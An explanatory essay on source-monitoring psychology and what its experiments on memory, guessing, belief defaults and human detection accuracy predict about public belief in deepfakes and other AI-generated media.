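# What source-monitoring research predicts about public belief in a world of synthetic media

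## How people decide where a memory came from

Source monitoring is the set of mental processes by which people decide where a memory, belief or perception came from. Someone might vividly remember a clip of a politician laughing at a question about a hospital closure, but not whether it came from the evening news, a parody account or an AI video generator. Most people in that position settle on an answer anyway. Their answer matters because a news broadcast, unlike a video generator, gives them reason to think the politician really laughed. Psychologists have studied how people reach such answers since the early 1980s, long before software could produce such a clip. Their findings yield predictions about how public belief will change as synthetic images, audio and video spread.

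### A memory carries no label

Most of this research uses the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in *Source Monitoring* (1993). According to the framework, a memory usually doesn't include a record of its origin, so people infer the origin from whatever else comes to mind with the memory. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual evidence: context, such as the time and place; sensory detail, such as colour or pitch; meaning and emotion; and traces of one's own mental work, such as the effort of reasoning something out or picturing it. For example, someone who remembers a news story with sound but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio.

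The framework grew out of a narrower puzzle about how people remember stories. In the 1970s, Marcia Johnson and John Bransford read people short stories, in one of which a spy threw a secret document into the fireplace. Listeners later claimed to have heard that the spy burned it, though the story didn't say so and the fire may not even have been lit. In the column *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalls worrying about what stops memory from becoming entirely fabricated if ordinary understanding keeps adding material to what people hear.

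In 1981, Johnson and Carol Raye described reality monitoring, the processes by which people separate what they perceived from what they imagined or inferred. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory, spatial and temporal detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the effort that went into making them. So when a memory is rich in sights and sounds and shows little sign of effort, people conclude that they perceived the event. The 1993 framework extended this reasoning to any set of origins a person might confuse, such as two speakers, two newspapers, or a dream and a film.

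The differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking experiences, so judging by vividness usually works but sometimes leads a person to mistake a dream for a real event. Johnson (2006) concludes that true and false memories arise in the same way. An unfamiliar kind of source can therefore mislead people whose memories work normally.

An experiment by Garrison and colleagues illustrates this inference. They gave 45 young adults familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Sometimes the participants saw or heard the whole pair, and sometimes they supplied the second word themselves. They then said the pair either aloud or silently in their heads. When asked afterwards whether they had perceived or imagined the second word, they were less accurate after listening than after reading, as one would expect if inner speech resembles a heard voice more than it resembles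 print. They also mistook their own completions for words they had been given more often than the reverse. One explanation that Garrison and colleagues discuss is that people need only a modest amount of perceptual detail to judge that a memory came from the outside world.

### A quick route and a slow one

People judge where a memory came from in two ways. The quick way relies on how the memory feels. If it is sharp and includes a studio backdrop and a caption, they conclude that it came from the news. In everyday remembering, people usually stop there. The slow way draws on other knowledge. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after working out that Frank was out of town that week. For the politician's clip, the slow way would mean asking whether a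 practised campaigner would laugh at such a question on camera, and whether anybody else reported it.

Slow reasoning about where a memory came from can still go wrong, because judgments of plausibility depend on expectations that may not fit the case. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This kind of inference works when sources behave as expected. It also feels much like remembering, and psychologists need a mathematical model to distinguish the two in their data.

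How people judge where a memory came from, and how much evidence they require, depends on what they are trying to do. These "flexible criteria," as Johnson and colleagues called them in 1993, can vary considerably. A witness who knows that a conviction may rest on the answer will search their memory harder than someone telling a story at dinner. In her column, Johnson also points out that the social setting helps determine which evidence counts and what error rate is acceptable.

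In a 2017 essay on fake news for *The Amplifier Magazine*, the psychologist Karen Mitchell applied this to how people read the news. Busy people facing a constant stream of stories are often rushed and distracted, and both conditions increase source errors by interfering with the slow route. Mitchell cites work in which people remembered welcome information as coming from a more reputable source than it had. Too much detail of certain kinds also makes people suspicious of a story. This suggests that gullibility about sources is only partly a trait and also depends on circumstances, so the same viewer may check a clip less carefully at breakfast than on a jury.

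### Encounter, source and truth

Three questions are easy to run together here. Did I come across this before? Where did it come from? Is it true?

People can recognise something they have encountered before from familiarity alone, without recalling when or where they encountered it. Psychologists call this item memory. Source memory is knowing where the thing came from or how it was labelled at the time. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) write in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* that recognition can succeed on fairly undifferentiated information, while a source judgement relies on more complete information. People can therefore find the laughing politician very familiar without knowing where they came across him.

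Remembering where a claim came from cannot establish whether it is true. People infer truth from the source, from plausibility and from what others say, and they can remember the source correctly while holding a false belief. When the American news anchor Brian Williams gave a false account on NBC of an event in the Iraq war, a viewer could remember exactly who had told the story, and on which channel, and still be wrong about what happened. Conversely, an account parodying a politician may quote a remark the politician did make, and an AI generator may illustrate a speech that really took place. Johnson uses the term "interpersonal reality monitoring" for judging whether other people's reports match reality, and she holds that it uses the same mental processes as judging one's own memories. She later extended the idea to the press, the courts and science, which check claims for the public.

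Keeping the questions apart also clarifies what each safeguard can do. Viewers who see a notice that a video is AI-generated learn about its source, but the video is no less familiar to them. The notice helps later only if they still remember it when the video comes to mind.

### What makes errors more likely

Similarity between sources is the cause of error that bears most directly on synthetic media. When people hear a speaker say some words and imagine others, they are more likely to claim later that they heard the imagined words if they imagined them in that speaker's voice. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found the same effect for objects. Across three studies, people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined when it looked like, or was related in meaning to, something they had seen. The error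 rate rose with the number of real objects that the imagined one resembled. This suggests that fabricated clips of public figures may be especially easy to misremember as genuine, because viewers have already seen a lot of real footage that the clips resemble. This extrapolates from pictured objects to politicians, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on the difference. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, describe how details of a real event can come to mind while a person is dealing with a related one, and combine with it to form a rich and convincing false memory.

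Sources can also resemble each other in how they are presented. In a sequel to her essay, Mitchell hypothesized that the more entertainment looks like news, the harder it becomes to keep track of which was which. She was thinking of television news magazines and docudramas. A phone feed goes further by showing a broadcaster, a comedian and an anonymous account one after another in the same frame, which removes much of the context that would have told them apart.

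Divided attention is the next cause of source errors, though the evidence is less consistent than textbook summaries suggest. According to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, poor attention when someone first encounters something damages memory for its source more than recognition. The usual explanation is that inattention disrupts binding, the process that joins separate features into one memory. A viewer may take in a face and a caption but fail to connect them, and later remember the face without the caption.

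Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024), in *Who Said What?*, found a different pattern. They had 102 people play police interviewers and watch five recorded witnesses describe an assault in a nightclub. Half also had to think up follow-up questions and write them down as they watched. The extra task worsened their memory for the details of the crime but did not affect their memory for which witness had supplied each detail, which was poor in both groups. This may be because the witnesses were five women of similar age who told much the same story, which could have made them so hard to tell apart that distraction had little further effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that distraction always impairs source memory more than memory for content.

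Delay makes it harder to tell where a memory came from because the details that identify its source fade or can't be retrieved, while the memory can still feel familiar with much less detail. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 people a week after they had worked with a chatbot. The participants had thought up short solutions to practical problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then written a sentence about each solution, doing each step sometimes alone and sometimes with the chatbot. When they saw the sentences again, they recognised 86.9% of those they had worked on. They correctly identified whether the underlying idea was their own or the AI's in 65.8% of cases, where guessing would have given 50%. They also overestimated how well they had done.

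The average hides a large spread:

| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Estimated chance of naming the idea's origin correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| Participant alone | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | Participant alone | 37.7% |

The bottom row is well below chance. People who had written up a chatbot's idea in their own words mostly remembered the idea as theirs. The framework's explanation is that the effort of writing left traces that people later mistook for the effort of having the idea. They may also have guessed that the idea and the sentence came from the same source. Zindulka and colleagues tested nobody on the first day, so they cannot say how much of the confusion was there from the start and how much developed over the week. The participants had also used the chatbot themselves, which is different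 from scrolling past someone else's video. One finding still applies to synthetic media, which is that people can remember content well but remember AI's part in it poorly.

The last condition is the question people face when they remember. In *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, 128 participants looked at a picture and described it in writing. Half then read an accurate text about the scene, and half read a text containing false details. In a surprise test, some participants answered only yes or no to whether each item had been in the picture, and the misled group said yes to the false details more often than the control group did. Other participants were asked where each item had come from, and the misleading text had no such effect on them. The misled participants seem to have had the information about source all along, but the yes-or-no question did not prompt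 them to use it. With only about 32 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, and a test given in the same session is weak evidence of what people will remember months later. But ordinary life seems much more like the yes-or-no test, because people are rarely asked where they saw something when they are having a conversation or deciding how to vote.

### What synthetic media takes away

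Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real or apparent person doing or saying something they never did or said. The hospital clip is a deepfake if AI generated it and the politician never laughed.

When someone remembers a synthetic clip, reality monitoring in the strict sense has no error to catch, because they did see the clip. The memory is full of visual detail and has no trace of having been imagined, so the viewer correctly judges that they perceived it. The mistake is to infer from the footage that the event happened in front of a camera. For most of the history of film, that was a fair inference when the footage showed a recognisable person, because moving pictures of a particular face speaking in its own voice were hard to produce without the person. There were always actors, misleading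 edits and docudramas, but they mostly came with other signs of what they were, such as a familiar performer, credits or a cinema ticket.

A cue is useful only to the extent that it occurs more often with one origin than with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of memories of genuine footage are rich in perceptual detail, compared with 10% of memories of fabrications. Rich detail is then nine times as likely in a memory of genuine footage, so someone who began at even odds should end up 90% sure that the footage was genuine. If generated clips become as detailed as recorded ones, both figures are 90%, and the same person should stay at 50%. Their memory is as vivid as before, but the vividness no longer helps them tell whether the event took place. If a generated clip still has visible flaws, the cue remains partly useful, but only for viewers who notice the flaws and continue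 to remember them.

People have learned over a lifetime to rely on vividness, which has mostly served them well, and they may not adjust how much weight they give it. Those who don't will tend to mistake fabrications for real events, while those who stop relying on vividness will also have less reason to believe genuine recordings, because the detail in them is no longer useful evidence.

People can still judge a clip by who posted it (context), whether it fits with what else they know (plausibility), and whether anyone independent has confirmed it (corroboration). But a distracted viewer never connects the clip with its context in the first place, and checking plausibility and corroboration takes a slower kind of judgment that people mostly do not use. One check that Mitchell recommended to careful readers in 2017 was to compare a news report of a speech with the videotape. The recording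 was the standard for testing everything else, but a careful reader now also has to ask where the recording came from.

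## Measuring memory for source, and what is guessed when it fails

Suppose that researchers show people the clip of the laughing politician with a notice that AI generated it, and ask them a month later where the clip came from. If 40% remember the notice and the other 60% guess, with half of the guesses right by luck, 70% will answer correctly. These numbers are invented, but in every experiment on source memory, the share of correct answers can overstate how many people remembered the source. This matters for predicting belief because people who cannot remember a source choose one that fits their expectations, which is called source guessing. When their expectations change, their answers can change too, even if they remember as much as before.

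### Why the share of correct answers misleads

In a typical experiment, people study items from two sources. They then see those items mixed with new ones, and either label each as new or name its source. The simplest score is the share of old items they attribute to the right source. Poor item memory lowers this score, because a person who thinks an old item is new won't name its source. Many researchers therefore count only the items that people recognised. But Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017), in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, point out that this conditional score still varies with overall recognition and with guessing. For example, if one source is the news, someone who remembers no sources and always answers "the news" will score 100% on news clips and 0% on clips from the other source.

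People can identify a source correctly much more often than they remember it. Participants in the chatbot experiment were right about an idea's origin roughly two-thirds of the time. After separating memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that participants remembered the origin of only 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. When participants had forgotten the origin, they guessed "with AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences. They also falsely claimed to have worked on about 39% of the sentences they had never seen that dealt with a problem from their own session.

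When asked how they had decided, 58.2% of participants mentioned writing style. Style is a reasonable clue to who wrote a sentence, but it doesn't reliably show who had the idea, which may be why people so often claimed a chatbot's idea as their own after writing it up themselves.

### A tree of memories and guesses

Psychologists separate memory from guessing with a multinomial processing tree, a diagram in which each branch is one sequence of mental steps that could lead to an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along a branch gives the probability of that sequence, and adding the probabilities of all the branches that end in the same answer gives the probability of that answer. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a widely used tree for source monitoring in 1996, and other researchers use a version for three sources.

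Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, used the three-source form to study how people remember whether a claim is true. They showed 328 people in the United States statements about the laws and customs of various countries. Each statement appeared for 4 seconds, followed for 1.5 seconds by "true", "false" or a question mark, which meant no verdict. Some statements were plausible, such as that Dubai has more skyscrapers than any other city (false). Others were implausible, such as that a person in France can marry someone who is dead (true). After checking 20 sums, the participants saw 36 of the statements again, mixed with 12 new ones. They said whether each was old and, if so, which verdict had come with it.

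Take a plausible statement that appeared with the verdict "false". A participant recognises it with probability D. Having recognised it, they remember the verdict with probability d and answer "false". If they have forgotten the verdict, they guess whether there was one at all (a_fb) and, if so, whether it was "true" (a_true). A participant who does not recognise the statement may still guess that it is old (b), and then has to guess about the verdict as well, with probabilities g_fb and g_true. Two branches therefore end in the wrong answer "true":

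P("true" when the verdict was "false") = D(1 − d) · a_fb · a_true + (1 − D) · b · g_fb · g_true

Researchers cannot observe any of these steps, but the new statements let them estimate the guessing. Nobody can remember a verdict on a statement they have never seen, so anyone who says that a new statement was old and "true" must be guessing. If participants give that answer twice as often as they say old and "false", then g_true is two-thirds. The researchers can then work out how much memory it takes to explain the answers to the old statements. Ford and Nadarevic's estimates for statements with the verdict "false" were:

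| Symbol | Probability of | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | recognising the statement | .70 | .79 |
| d | remembering the verdict on a recognised statement | .76 | .62 |
| a_fb | guessing that a recognised statement had a verdict | .44 | .56 |
| a_true | guessing that this verdict was "true" | .54 | .29 |
| b | guessing that an unrecognised statement is old | .43 | .37 |
| g_fb | guessing that an unrecognised statement had a verdict | .73 | .64 |
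| g_true | guessing that this verdict was "true" | .65 | .36 |

For plausible statements, the first branch comes to .70 × .24 × .44 × .54, or about .04, and the second to .30 × .43 × .73 × .65, or about .06. Participants should therefore call about 10% of these statements true. They should correctly answer "false" for about 60%, with 53 percentage points coming from memory for the verdict (.70 × .76) and the other 7 from guessing.

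Now let d fall to .30, a hypothetical value for a verdict that most people have forgotten, and leave everything else as it was. The answer "true" rises to about 18% and the correct answer falls to about 34%. The same calculation for implausible statements gives a milder result:

| Statement with the verdict "false" | Verdict memory (d) | Answer "true" | Answer "false" | Answer "no verdict" | Answer "new" |
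|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | .76 (measured) | 10% | 60% | 13% | 17% |
| Plausible | .30 (hypothetical) | 18% | 34% | 31% | 17% |
| Implausible | .62 (measured) | 7% | 64% | 16% | 13% |
| Implausible | .30 (hypothetical) | 11% | 49% | 27% | 13% |

Most of the lost correct answers become "no verdict" rather than "true". Someone who forgets that a fact-checker rejected a claim will more often think that nobody checked it than that somebody confirmed it. For plausible statements, "true" answers would outnumber "false" ones only if d fell below about .07, which would require nearly everyone to forget the verdict. For implausible statements, "true" answers would not outnumber "false" ones even if nobody remembered the verdict. A real delay would also lower D, and people may guess differently after a month than after a few minutes, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than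 their size.

The tree is also built on assumptions about memory. One is that remembering is all or nothing, whereas in rival models the strength of a memory varies continuously. Another is that people can remember an item's source only if they first recognise the item. Cooper and colleagues compared this tree with one in which one process retrieves the item and its source together, and another gives only a sense of familiarity. They used data from six groups, including older adults and patients with hippocampal damage, and their conclusions about who had poor item memory or poor source memory depended on which tree they used.

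For the plausible statements above, switching trees would change the recognition figure from .70 to about .36, because the new figure would cover only cases in which people had not retrieved the verdict. The predicted answers would be the same, so the worked example holds with either tree. But the claim that people's "item memory" is .70 holds only with the tree used above.

### Plausibility shapes the guess

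Plausibility had a large effect on guessing. When participants recognised a statement but had forgotten its verdict, and guessed that it had been given one, they guessed "true" 54% of the time for plausible statements and 29% of the time for implausible ones. For statements they did not recognise, the figures were 65% and 36%.

Surprise had the opposite effect on memory for the verdict. When participants recognised an implausible statement, they remembered its verdict 77% of the time if it was "true" but only 62% of the time if it was "false". For plausible statements, where "false" was the surprising verdict, they remembered "false" slightly better than "true", by 76% to 73%. Ford and Nadarevic had predicted that surprise would also help people recognise the statements, but participants recognised plausible statements better when the verdict was "true" and implausible ones better when it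 was "false". Ford and Nadarevic could not fully explain why.

The usual scores would have hidden most of this, including the finding that participants tended to guess the expected verdict but remembered the surprising one better. Across all the old statements, they correctly classified plausible statements more often when the statements were true than when they were false, which looks like better memory for expected verdicts. Among recognised statements only, the interaction between plausibility and verdict was no longer statistically significant.

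These two effects oppose each other when a fabrication is believable. Learning that it is fake is surprising, which may help people remember that at first. Once they forget, its plausibility makes them more likely to guess that it was real. The belief that the politician laughed would be hardest to correct among viewers who already thought the politician callous.

The experiment probably understates how much plausibility can matter. In a pretest, 40 other people rated the plausible statements 7.1 out of 10 on average and the implausible ones 4.1, a modest difference compared with the range of claims on a social media feed. Ford and Nadarevic also did not ask the participants themselves how plausible they found the statements, and a statement that surprised one person may have seemed obvious to another.

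Participants were much worse at remembering that a statement had carried no verdict, doing so for 23% of the plausible statements they recognised and 43% of the implausible ones. An absent verdict presumably leaves little to remember. People may therefore struggle to say later whether a clip had no AI notice or had one they forgot.

### Whether belief is the default

Plausibility would matter less if people believed every claim they had not managed to reject. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, attributed that view to the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. On the Spinozan account, people accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and rejecting it takes an extra step. On the Cartesian account, named after René Descartes, people can understand a claim without accepting it, and then judge whether it is true.

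Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so a book with no tag is one that nobody has assessed. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a novel without its tag then looks like non-fiction. A viewer who has lost the label on a fabricated clip will therefore take the clip to be genuine if the Spinozan account is right, but will have to settle the question by other means if the Cartesian account is right.

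To test the accounts, Gilbert and colleagues told 35 students that they would be learning Hopi words from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The supposed Hopi words were nonsense. After most sentences the word "true" or "false" appeared, sometimes followed immediately by an interruption in which a tone sounded and the student had to press a button. Without the interruption, students later identified 55% of both the true and the false sentences correctly. With it, they identified 58% of the true sentences but only 35% of the false ones, as one would expect if the interruption had stopped them from tagging sentences as false.

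One objection is that interrupted students had forgotten the verdict and guessed "true". Gilbert and colleagues replied that when students mistook unseen sentences for old ones, they called them false more often than true. This shows how people guess about statements they do not recognise (g_true in the tree). The objection concerns statements that they recognise but whose verdict they have forgotten (a_true), and people may guess differently about those. Gilbert and colleagues also argued that unsure students should have hesitated, and found that students answered interrupted items no more slowly than uninterrupted ones. That evidence is indirect, and each student saw only two interrupted sentences of each kind.

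Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested the accounts with the three-source tree. They asked 208 German speakers to memorise 60 claims about invented products, such as a jam supposedly made without additives, and to imagine that a consumer protection institute had checked the claims. A green badge marked a claim as true, a red badge marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge. In one group 36 of the 48 badges were green, and in the other 36 were red. Each group learned in advance which verdict was more common.

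If people tag only falsehoods, they should remember red badges better than green ones in both groups. Nadarevic and Bell also tested a third account, on which people tag whatever violates their expectations, so that they should remember whichever badge is rarer. The results fitted neither:

| | Most claims true | Most claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered a "true" badge | 62% | 61% |
| Remembered a "false" badge | 66% | 57% |
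| Guessed "true", claim recognised | 66% | 26% |
| Guessed "true", claim not recognised | 73% | 28% |

The memory figures are for claims that participants recognised, and the guessing figures are for cases in which they thought there had been a badge. Memory for "true" and "false" badges did not differ significantly in either group. Nadarevic and Bell recruited enough people to reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one.

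The guesses, by contrast, differed between the groups. The first group had seen 75% green badges and the second 25%, and people guessed "true" at close to those rates. If people treated a claim as true whenever they forgot its badge, the second group should not have guessed "false" nearly three-quarters of the time. Nadarevic and Bell conclude that their results favour the Cartesian account. Most earlier experiments that separated memory from guessing also supported it.

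The question is not completely settled, because in several experiments people have remembered truth better than falsity, the reverse of what the Spinozan account predicts. In *The importance of truth*, Ford and Nieznański (2025) gave 82 undergraduates statements labeled both as true or false and as important or unimportant. Among the statements that participants consciously recollected, the estimated chance of retrieving both labels together was 42% for "true and important" and between 4% and 6% for every other combination. Ford and Nieznański suggest that people treat truth as worth remembering. Their analysis assumed that memory for the true-or-false label on its own was the same for every kind of statement, so the result is about how the labels combine in memory and does not by itself show that people remember "true" better overall.

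Usefulness may explain some of the disagreement. Knowing that a twyrin is not a doctor is useless, whereas knowing that a washing powder is not eco-friendly may change what a person buys. Nadarevic compared definitions with comparisons between things in *Effects of Statement Type and Study Context on Memory* (2025). According to Ford and Nieznański, people tended to remember "true" better than "false" for definitions, but the tendency was weaker for comparisons, which still tell the reader something when they are false. A warning that a politician never laughed at a hospital closure seems useful in the same way, so people should remember it about as well as a confirmation. But if people remember truth better in general, they will forget warnings about fakes sooner than confirmations.

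### Whether people note an AI origin at all

In these experiments, the verdict was the most important thing on the screen after the claim itself, but a website's use of AI usually gets less attention. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked whether people keep track of it without being prompted. They had 101 German speakers imagine preparing for a pub quiz and read 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Based on a pilot study, the researchers expected people to see three of the sites as AI-authored and three as human-authored. In a surprise memory test, participants saw the statements again with 42 new ones and had to say which site each old statement had come from.

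The researchers examined which sites people confused with each other. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that AI wrote it, will pick another AI chatbot rather than Wikipedia. So if people sort what they read by AI or human origin, they should confuse sites within each category more often than across the two. A processing tree model separates this effect from lucky guesses.

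Participants recognised the statements well, with an estimated probability of .79. When they had forgotten which site a statement came from, their estimated probability of remembering the type of author was .12 for human-authored sites and zero for AI-authored sites. They guessed "AI" about half the time, which matches the share of AI sites but would also result from guessing at random.

Metzger and colleagues caution that participants may not have attended to sources at all, since they hardly ever remembered the specific website either. The result therefore does not show that people forget AI origin more easily than other sources. It does suggest that the verdict memory of roughly 60% to 75% in the experiments on truth overestimates what people would remember from everyday browsing. The chatbot users who remembered the origin of 39% of their ideas had done the work themselves, whereas someone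 reading for a quiz answer may never store the origin at all.

### Two predictions about forgotten labels

The first prediction is that people who forget a label will judge by plausibility instead. Forgetting should increase belief most for plausible fabrications and reduce it most for strange but genuine recordings. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same fabricated clip of a politician, labelled as fake, varying how well it fits the politician's reputation, and asking about it weeks later. The share of people who call the clip genuine should rise faster when it fits. If people believed by default, the share would rise about equally in both cases.

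The second prediction is that people who forget a source will also guess from their beliefs about how common fakes are. Nadarevic and Bell's estimates imply that, when participants recognised a claim but had forgotten its badge, those who had seen mostly true claims would call it true about 38% of the time and false about 19%. Those who had seen mostly false claims would call it true about 20% of the time and false more than half the time. These figures are the same whichever badge the claim really had. As people come to expect more fakes, they should therefore reject more of both the fabrications and the genuine recordings whose labels they have forgotten, without getting any better at telling them apart.

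The evidence for both predictions comes from written claims and from tests within the same session. For the second prediction, the experimenters also told participants the true proportion of falsehoods, and participants then saw it for themselves. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate how common fakes are from news stories, conversation and the fakes they happen to catch, and their estimates may be far off. The experiments also do not show what happens when the two influences conflict, as when a believable clip appears in a feed that the viewer thinks is full of fakes. Ford and Nadarevic varied plausibility while keeping "true" and "false" verdicts equally common, and Nadarevic and Bell varied how common the verdicts were while using claims of middling credibility.

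## Telling real from synthetic at the moment of viewing

Most clips reach people without a label. Someone who sees the laughing politician on a phone has to decide within seconds, largely from the clip itself, whether a camera recorded the laugh. If viewers could do that reliably, they would have little need for labels.

### A check that every video passes

When people look at something, they can usually tell whether they are seeing it or imagining it, but this is different from telling whether it is synthetic. Researchers call this ability perceptual reality monitoring, which is reality monitoring applied to the present moment. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* that people can confuse seeing with imagining because the brain reuses its perceptual system for imagination. The brain therefore doesn't have to maintain a second system,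 but the same activity can mean either that something is there or that the person is picturing it.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, compared three accounts of how people tell perception from imagination. The first is that the brain might keep perceived and imagined signals separate. The second is that it might discount any signal that matches what the person meant to imagine. This would explain a 1910 experiment in which Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected pictures of the same objects there, and none of them noticed. The third is that the two signals might add up, so that an experience counts as real when the total passes a threshold.

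Dijkstra and Fleming asked people to imagine a tilted striped pattern while they looked at flickering noise. On the tenth and last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern faded in, either at the imagined tilt or at right angles to it. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knows that a real pattern may appear starts looking for it. Among 272 participants, 41% said the pattern was real when it matched what they were imagining, compared with 25% when it did not. Those who called a matching pattern real also reported more vivid imagery on that trial, 3.1 compared with 2.2 on a five-point scale. We would expect this if the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together. If it kept them apart, the match should have made no difference, and if it discounted expected signals, the match should have made people less likely to say "real".

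A later brain-imaging experiment, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), traced the combined signal to the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain. Fluctuations in its activity predicted when people would confuse imagination with reality. People probably don't rely on the signal's strength alone, and Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that they also use their sense of control over an image.

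None of this can expose a synthetic video, and neither can reality monitoring in memory, because the video is a real stimulus whose apparent origin is false. Dijkstra and Fleming warn that virtual signals could become indistinguishable from reality, but they are referring to brain stimulation and virtual reality, whereas people watching a politician on a phone know that the politician is not in the room.

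Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the threshold for judging an image real shifts with circumstances. In 1910 a hidden projector was such an unlikely explanation that Perky's participants may have needed more evidence than people would now. Viewers judging where a video came from can also demand more or less evidence, and psychologists can measure that separately from their skill at telling real from synthetic.

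### Skill and leaning

Signal detection theory describes such judgements with two numbers. Discrimination, written d′, is how well a person separates genuine clips from synthetic ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person demands before saying "real". Both depend on H, the share of genuine clips that the viewer calls real, and F, the share of synthetic clips that the viewer calls real:

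d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve: z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell real media from synthetic media. The value of c is negative when the viewer leans towards answering "real" and positive when the viewer leans towards "fake".

A hypothetical viewer calls 80% of genuine clips and 60% of fakes real. The corresponding z values are 0.84 and 0.25, so her d′ is about 0.59 and her c is about −0.55. If half the clips are fake, she gets 60% of her answers right. A more suspicious viewer calls only 40% of genuine clips and 20% of fakes real. He also gets 60% right and has a d′ of about 0.59, but his c is about +0.55. Reporting only their 60% accuracy would hide the fact that she believes most fakes and he rejects most genuine clips.

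### How often people get it right

In pooled studies, people's accuracy at telling real from synthetic media is close to chance. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found accuracy of 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. The uncertainty was large (38% to 83% for audio), so they could not rule out chance. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 56% accuracy for faces across 36 studies. They concluded that people perform better than chance, though results varied widely between studies.

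Such averages mix generators of very different ages, so experiments on particular generators are more informative. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used faces from StyleGAN2, which Nvidia released in 2020, and manipulated videos from a collection of the same year. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 young adults on faces from Adobe's Firefly and voices cloned with a tool from ElevenLabs. The cloned voices came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), which had tested them on 50 people.

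In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), people judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Their scores are in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged 1,800 genuine videos and about 16,000 synthetic ones from nine generators.

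| Material | Genuine items called real | Synthetic items called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces (2020) | 67% | 69% | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Manipulated videos (2020) | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| Firefly faces | 74% | 43% | 0.85 | −0.24 |
| Cloned voices, Ivory | 56% | 49% | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Cloned voices, Lavan | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 86% | 15% | 2.09 | −0.02 |
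| Crisis videos, nine generators | 72% | 34% | 1.00 | −0.08 |

The d′ and c values for Firefly faces and cloned voices are averages over participants. The others are calculated from pooled percentages, which can understate d′. Reviewers of the crisis videos could also answer "uncertain", and did so about 5% of the time.

People lean towards answering "real" throughout, though only very slightly for the portraits. Output from newer generators is not always harder to detect. Students could not distinguish StyleGAN2 faces from photographs, whereas people caught about 85% of the much later synthetic portraits, perhaps because those had a recognisable look. Of the recent material, cloned voices are the hardest to detect.

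How researchers select their test material also affects the results. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult Midjourney pictures, and 165 people got only 54% right. Lavan and colleagues also screened out recordings with obvious flaws, reasoning that anyone who meant to deceive would do the same. Results from hand-picked material are therefore the better guide to deliberate deception, while those from unselected output better reflect the rest of what people see in their feeds.

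In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged whether 36 video clips of ordinary scenes were real or AI-generated, and they were right 60% of the time. Half the clips came from the generators Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. Participants often mistook nature footage for AI-generated video.

### When nobody mentions fakes

All these participants knew they were looking for fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when viewers don't know to look for them. They randomly split 1,093 people in the United Kingdom into three groups, and everyone first watched a minute of a genuine interview with the actor Tom Cruise. The first group then saw five more genuine clips of him. The second saw four of those clips and a well-made deepfake. The third saw the same clips as the second, after a warning that at least one was a deepfake.

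Among viewers given no warning, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips, so the deepfake did not detectably raise suspicion. Younger people and those who already knew about deepfakes reported oddities more often, whether or not a deepfake was present.

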